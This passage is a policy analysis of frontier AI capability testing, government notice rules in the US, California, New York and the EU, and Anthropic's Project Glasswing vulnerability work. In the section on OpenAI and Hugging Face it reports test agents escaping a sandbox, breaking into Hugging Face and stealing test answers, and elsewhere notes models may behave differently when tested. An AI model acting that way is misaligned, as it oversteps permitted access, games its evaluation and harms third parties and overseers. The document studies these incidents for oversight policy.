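But the trial does not show that the flag on Opus 4 was a false alarm. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. Real attackers might be more determined and work for longer than eight weeks, but they would have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

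Test scores may not predict real harm in ordinary uses of AI either. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warmer made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. Tests probably predict harm from software attacks more reliably, because a tester can run the whole attack on a computer and see whether it works.

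### Performance that testers fail to draw out

A low score is reassuring only if the testers measured the most the model can do. Adler doubted that Anthropic had done this with Opus 4. Anthropic found that the finished model scored higher on one of the virology tasks than the version without safety training, so removing a model's refusals does not always reveal its full ability.

Testers may also give a model too few resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests from September 2026, examined a task in which models analysed and designed RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.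 Because a well-funded attacker could pay for more computing time, the reviewers recommended that Anthropic report how the score changes as the budget grows.

Models may also behave differently when they are tested, so a low score can hide an ability that they would show in real use.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

Developers keep improving models after release, and users find better ways to instruct them and connect them to new tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system can do outside the test. A model that can only answer questions in a test may later be able to order materials or run code for a customer.

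Developers can deal with part of this problem by testing again. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company had to repeat its full tests if a model was notably more capable, meaning at least a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or if six months' worth of improvements in training and elicitation had built up. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic still ran some automated tests.

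Six months is a long interval when models are improving quickly. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. Retesting is also much less useful for open-weight models, because if a later test reveals a danger, the developer cannot add a filter to copies people have already downloaded.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

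A test stops being informative when it flags every model, and testers then call it saturated. If the test in the example above flagged all 1,000 models, a flagged model would have a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test.

This has happened to many biological question sets. Epoch AI found that models scored mostly below expert level in early 2023 but later scored clearly above it on most of the public sets. Low scores had been good evidence that a model added little risk, but high scores are ambiguous because the questions don't cover practical skill or access to equipment. Some sets were also easier than they looked. In one, models had to find errors that the test's makers had put into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct version.

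Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

Harder tests would help, but they take time to create and usually need experts to mark them. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had introduced a new automated test for the most advanced biological and chemical abilities since 28 May.

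### Too little time to test

Tests tend to take longest when their results matter most. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the closer a model is to a capability threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company under pressure from competitors has a strong reason to stop testing before it has an answer. Adler therefore suggests a legal minimum testing period for the leading models, so that careful companies would not fall behind hasty ones.

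Some useful tests take longer than a company is likely to wait before releasing a model. The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. Experiments on computers can be slow too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and another 47 did coding and agent tasks. Anthropic, which had supported a laboratory trial, complained that more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

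A slow trial can still help researchers interpret quick tests. If they know how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory, they can better judge what a given score on a quick test means. Epoch AI suggests running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release, though the results would not show whether a particular new model is dangerous.

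Another way to deal with slow verification is to take precautions before it is finished. Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model, so its response did not have to wait for the results. This works when the safeguard places a manageable burden on the developer and can be removed later. A government would reasonably want more certainty before closing laboratories or recalling a product.

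### Models already in use inside the company

Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal models more capable than those they sell. Employees may use such a model for weeks or months before release, and a thief might steal it during that time. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from this internal use or theft. Adler also notes that a company could use a dangerous model internally without announcing it, perhaps with little monitoring.

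The date of the test also affects how much notice everyone else gets. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in November. The agency in the earlier example needs 10 months to respond if it is unprepared but uses AI. If the developer tests the model in January and tells the agency at once, the agency has just enough time. If the agency hears nothing until May, it has only 6 months.

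A warning also depends on somebody running the test. In mid-2025 Epoch AI could find no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risks. Several of these companies publish model weights, so a careful test at Anthropic might be the only advance notice of what these companies' later models will be able to do.

### Known weapons and new ones in 2026

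By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, as able to help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. By then the company had been running and improving its level 3 safeguards for a year, so the early decision on Opus 4 had given it useful practice.

Anthropic's harder question was whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded group would need to develop a new weapon. It judged that Mythos 5 could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

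The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that it was probably below this threshold, but they were more worried about how Anthropic had reached that judgement. It relied heavily on the opinions of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for some other risks, but had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. A developer has a financial interest in finding that its product is safe, so an outside check would make the result much easier to trust.

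In February 2026, Anthropic changed its commitments, partly because the tests proved so hard to interpret. It separated the measures it would take regardless of competitors from those it recommended for the whole industry, and replaced some firm commitments with public goals. It also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the reports and the review provisions.

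Anthropic's original plan also depended on tests to persuade governments and other companies to act when a model crossed a threshold. But Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak. A company can add a filter because it cannot rule out a danger, but legislators already reluctant to regulate can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

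## Whether developers' notice reaches a government able to act

When a developer's tests reveal a dangerous ability, officials can prepare only if someone tells them. In the United States, developers can give notice through voluntary testing agreements or under a presidential order of June 2026, while laws in California and New York require some reports. The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties. These arrangements differ in what triggers notice, how early it comes, who receives it, what the recipient may do, and what happens to a developer that fails to give it.

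### Voluntary notice to the US government

The federal body with the most practice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Center's staff can test these companies' models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests, and experts from other agencies can take part in classified settings.

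Some officials with the right skills therefore see models early. The number of evaluations doesn't show whether any evaluation changed a release or led an agency to prepare. The Center's position is also fragile. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the Center had no permanent legal standing in May, and Meta was not among the five developers.

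President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme following the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and officials choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen their own security.

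The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or to approve releases. Officials alarmed by a model would have to persuade the developer to wait or find their authority in another law. They could act on a warning about hacking through a clearinghouse the order also set up, in which agencies and companies look for software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. The order has no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

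Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not disclose the contents even though the framework itself is not classified. It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who receives the results and how soon.

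A third federal initiative involves hardly any notice to government. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditors report to a committee of each company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

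### State duties in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. Legislators set no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

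Other information goes privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

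Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is the duty in SB 53 most likely to give officials a warning before a model is released and before anyone is harmed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It borrows California's main definitions but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does. A developer has 72 hours from the time it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Summaries of internal risks are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

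In New York, developers' notices go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write more detailed rules and charge developers for its running costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will work with a research centre at Binghamton University that has $55 million in funding and will evaluate AI systems independently. This should help with verification, a task not obviously suited to an emergency services agency.

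From January, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement in order to operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but gives officials no information about the model.

Neither law lets the office that receives a report delay a release or shut a model down. Officials can read the reports, pass some of them to other authorities and publish an anonymised summary each year. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties from developers that break the rules. California's limit is $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

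### Notice under the EU's AI Act

European notice can come earlier because it usually depends on the amount of computation used in training, which developers plan in advance. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since developers reserve computing power before they train a large model, they may have to give notice before the model has any abilities. The Commission then knows that a powerful model is coming but not what it will be able to do.

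Information about what a model can do arrives later. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give the Office a report on a model's risks, normally by the time they put the model on the European market, and a first report of any serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused.

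The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act as adopted lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Center's agreements | Order 14409 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
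|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer agrees to a test | Developer offers a model with strong hacking ability | Incident, internal risk assessment or release | Same as SB 53 | Training computation, incident or release |
| Timing | Before release, by agreement | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, or earlier if the developer asks for a decision | Incidents in 15 days, internal risks about every 3 months | Incidents in 72 hours, internal risks every quarter | 2 weeks after the developer knows the model will pass the threshold, with a risk report by release |
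| Recipient | Commerce Department and other federal experts | NSA and other federal agencies | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Commission's AI Office |
| Powers | Test and advise | Test, help choose partners, coordinate repairs | Review, share, publish summaries | Review, share, publish summaries, make rules | Demand documents, test, restrict or withdraw |
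| Penalty for silence | None | None | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Complete but unpublished in September | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 | In force |

### An ability found during training

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a large American developer starts training a model that it knows will pass both computing thresholds. On 1 March its staff discover that the unfinished model can break into the control systems of water utilities. Training ends on 1 April and employees start using the model. The company plans to give it to a few American partners on 1 July and sell it everywhere on 1 September, and nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

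| Date | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | European AI Office | A large model is coming |
| 1 March at the earliest, 1 June at the latest | NSA and other federal agencies, if the company takes part | The model's hacking ability |
| Any date before 1 September | The Center, if the company submits the model | Whatever its tests find |
| 30 April or 30 July | New York's office, and California's at about the same time | A summary of risks from internal use |
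| 1 July | The public | A summary of the company's risk assessments |
| 1 September | European AI Office | The code's full report on risks, if the company signed |

The due date for the state summaries depends on what counts as internal use. If the company treats its March tests as an assessment of internal use, New York's summary is due by 30 April. If it assesses internal use only after employees start using the finished model, the summary is due by 30 July. By then the public will have had a summary for a month, because giving the model to partners for their own use counts as deployment under the New York law. No incident report is due in either state, since there has been no incident.

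The recipient with the most power over the model is the last to learn what it can do. The AI Office could request more information in January, but it would have no particular reason to choose this model. The federal agencies could help utilities repair their systems, but they depend entirely on the company choosing to inform them. New York's office will probably receive some notice because the law requires it, but it can only pass the information on.

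How much this delay matters depends on when others catch up. Suppose an open-weight model matches the ability on 1 January 2028, and the agency responsible for water needs 10 months to respond, the figure used earlier for an unprepared agency with AI tools: 1 month to verify, 3 to decide and 6 to implement. If the agency hears on 1 March 2027, it finishes just in time. If it hears on 1 June, it completes half of the implementation by 1 January. If it hears only when New York passes on a summary on 30 July, it completes about a sixth.

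The federal arrangements are unusually well suited to the ability in this example. If the model could instead help someone make a biological weapon, the order's framework would not apply, and early federal notice would depend on the Center, which tests for biological risks. A Chinese developer that published its model's weights might tell none of these bodies, and American officials would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices.

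### OpenAI and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how little a reporting duty may cover. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a test environment without internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

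Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that any state law required it to do so. Only California's law was in force at the time, but New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, such as death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

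The remaining kind involves a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but perhaps without hiding anything. They were being tested on their hacking ability, not on whether they would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the damage was small and far from mass casualties.

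A developer would often need a full investigation to answer these questions, but a report is meant to let officials start one. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report information likely to change anyone's view of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and security failures. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, since officials could not have learned from a date and a short description how secure OpenAI's test environment was or how long the company took to notice the escape.

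Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the opposite approach, arguing that SB 53 leaves companies room to experiment because it bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Narrow duties are cheaper to comply with, but a reporting duty that applies only after deaths or injuries cannot provide much advance warning.

### California's first year

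The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) is an assessment of how to put SB 53 into practice. Singer and colleagues find that several risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented problems. For example, models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

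Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that may not work. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and relies on public bodies to check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended this approach. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs better evaluators, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

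So far there is more evidence that California trusts AI developers to comply with SB 53 than that it verifies their compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public cannot judge how well this has worked, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

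California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reacted to the incidents of 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a broader bill that included a "kill switch" for dangerous models. But on 18 September 2026, after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one and how to widen incident reporting, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the proposals he released two months later, which are not yet law. They include independent testing throughout training, broader incident reports and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

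OpenAI, which opposed the 2024 bill, now wants California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Information therefore seems to have changed some positions that looked fixed. But this information was public and arrived after models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the change is poor evidence that confidential advance notice would have had the same effect.

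### Secrets and delay

Developers have reason to worry about who else might see their reports, which may contain trade secrets or details that could help somebody repeat an attack, such as a model's break-in at a water utility. California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests and limit access to reports on internal use. The federal order provides for similar protections. These safeguards weaken the case for withholding information from officials, though governments still suffer leaks and break-ins.

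Confidentiality can also keep a warning from the people who need it. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal risks. New York's law expressly lets its office share both incident reports and internal summaries with other government bodies. This difference could matter a lot in the water example, because the summary was the only required report on the model's internal use and the state couldn't repair the utilities itself.

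Arnold and Llerena want states to share such information with federal agencies, which have more expertise in national security. They also point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. Under such an agreement, American officials might learn about an American model from the Commission.

The objection about delay is strongest for the federal order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to allow for up to 30 extra days before release and to warn customers about possible delays. The delay may harm security as well as sales. The access period comes before the release to trusted partners, who may include operators of critical infrastructure, so a full 30-day review could give them a month less to use the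 model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

A developer can avoid much of this delay by giving officials access while it is still running its own tests. Most other kinds of notice need not delay a release. A company can send New York a quarterly summary and release a model the same day, which the waiting periods Amodei has proposed would not allow. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 53, objected instead to the time and money companies would spend preparing for hypothetical risks. This burden is probably small for a company with revenue above $500 million, particularly one that already assesses these risks for its own purposes.

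### Favours and grudges

Notice gives officials influence over the companies that provide it. Under the federal order, officials set secret thresholds and help to choose which organisations get a powerful model early, and they could use these decisions to reward friends. Levi and colleagues expect no penalty for developers that stay out, but think those developers may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Developers may therefore find it hard to refuse, even though the scheme is formally voluntary.

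The White House denies any such aim. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that the administration is not in the business of "picking winners and losers". The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this denial. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons, a step that a federal judge later called "Orwellian". Tom's Hardware also reports that the Center's new director, Collin Burns, was forced out after four days, at a time when White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

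Even so, the hostility evidently did not shut Anthropic out, since it renegotiated its testing agreement with the Center and was among the companies that reviewed the draft framework. Officials could reduce the suspicion by publishing the rules for choosing partners while keeping the tests secret. Congress could also give the Center a permanent legal basis, which would make it harder for a future administration to grant its evaluations as a favour. Some members had drafted bills to do this, but none had passed by May.

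### Why a developer might keep quiet

A company that reports a problem may face bad publicity, lawsuits and a delayed product. Let *c* be the cost of reporting, *q* the chance that the authorities would discover its silence and *F* the fine. If the company cares only about these costs, it gains by reporting when

*qF* > *c*.

If reporting would cost a developer $20 million, staying silent would be cheaper in California even if discovery were certain, because the maximum fine there is $1 million. Under the EU's rules, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. If reporting would cost that company €20 million, it would be better off reporting once the chance of discovery passed about 7%.

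A scandal over a hidden danger could cost a company far more than a $1 million fine. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, which raises *q*. But if higher fines punish the incident as well as the failure to report it, companies that come forward will also pay more. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

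A developer can also avoid reporting risks by not assessing them. The state laws require summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. This loophole is limited because each large developer's framework must explain how it assesses these risks, and New York can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. But a company could still write a vague framework and run tests that are easy to pass, so Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for the assessments themselves.

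They also suggest that companies report on a regular schedule instead of at each release, which would give them less reason to rush their tests. During an emergency, a company could send a brief notice and provide the details after dealing with the problem. Aviation offers a precedent for protecting people who come forward. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident.

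Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that companies don't suffer for having looked carefully. Such reports would work well for studying trends but would be much less useful to an official trying to protect water utilities, who needs to know which model can break into them and who already has it.

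## Two warnings given in 2026: software vulnerabilities and cryptography

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an unusually specific warning about a dangerous ability. It announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and it gave organisations that maintain important software early access to the model. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

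Both warnings came from developers before the ability was widely available, so they are good tests of what a warning can achieve. Most of the work on software flaws had to start after the warning, whereas cryptographers had already spent decades preparing replacements for vulnerable methods because they feared a different threat, quantum computers.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million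 times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete exercises of that difficulty before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

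These simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but the Institute could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. The model at first failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then solved the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Officials who relied on the initial result would soon have underestimated the model.

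### Who received access

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it had no safeguards it trusted to stop criminals from misusing the model. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

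The first partners were mostly technology companies. PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed its own agreement for access on 1 June. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many organisations that run essential services therefore had about eight weeks less with the model than Microsoft did. The delay was not entirely Anthropic's choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout, partly because officials worried about a shortage of computing power.

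These organisations would have learned from a conventional warning that attackers might soon find flaws in their software. With access to the model, they could also find the flaws themselves, which made verification much quicker.

### What defenders fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest success. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, Mozilla had fixed 22 that it found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, so the main gain was speed. Conditions were close to ideal because Mozilla controls Firefox's code, pays programmers to repair it, and can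 send updates straight to users.

Open-source software is often harder to repair because its maintainers may be volunteers with other jobs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
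|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic had good reasons to expect the share of reported flaws that had been patched to rise. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period remained. Anthropic also suspected that it had missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. By November the 90 days had long passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would have remained unpatched more than five months later. That percentage is approximate because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

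Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or about 23 a week. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check and warns that they may include false positives. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

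### A dispute over the count

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, and calls the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and finds that they count different things. VulnCheck's 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

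The 5,087 reports are a better denominator for judging the response than the 37,966 "candidates". In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), candidates are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced before anyone checked them. Anthropic had not told maintainers about most of these, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. The larger number is useful for judging whether Anthropic can check its own discoveries fast enough. It plainly cannot, since outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates by November.

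Those firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. VulnCheck doubts this figure because Anthropic has marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. But the percentage includes real flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, so it doesn't measure useful discoveries. It also doesn't show how many of the unreviewed candidates are real.

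VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that defenders learned of the flaws first, which was the project's aim. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody reported in advance.

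The dispute also covers only the part of Glasswing that outsiders can see. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly repairs it, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's ledger. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but does not give the number fixed. Its evidence of the partners' repairs is indirect, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. Companies using a different Anthropic model to scan their own code had patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The open-source figures may therefore make the overall response look slower than it was, though nobody outside the partner companies can check by how much.

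### Too many reports

For each report, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor reports that other people had generated with AI.

The experience of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, shows how much time a bad report can waste. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos. Only one was real, and it was minor. By November curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the 34 whose status VulnCheck gives, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were minor ones and 9 were still waiting for a decision. On 26 October the curl project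 stopped accepting private reports of minor and moderate flaws because of an "avalanche" from all sources, and it now takes them only in public.

Private reporting keeps a flaw hidden from attackers until it is fixed. The curl project weakened security by giving up that protection for less serious flaws, because it could not handle the volume of reports.

Anthropic had identified human checking as the bottleneck by May, and said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to repairing them. But the scanner it offered to open-source projects in October speeds up reporting by leaving much of the checking to maintainers, who are already overloaded. This suits well-staffed projects better than struggling ones, though joining is optional and some projects had asked for unchecked reports.

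More warning would help little where nobody has time to read it. For open-source software, paid staff to check reports and write fixes would probably have helped more than another few months of warning. These staff would also have been useful no matter which model or person found the flaws, which is a reason to favour general capacity.

### How long the lead lasted

Other developers caught up quickly on some measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the Institute's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. By 12 June Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as publicly available, so OpenAI had matched the result within about two months of the April announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics emphasised GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of tests.

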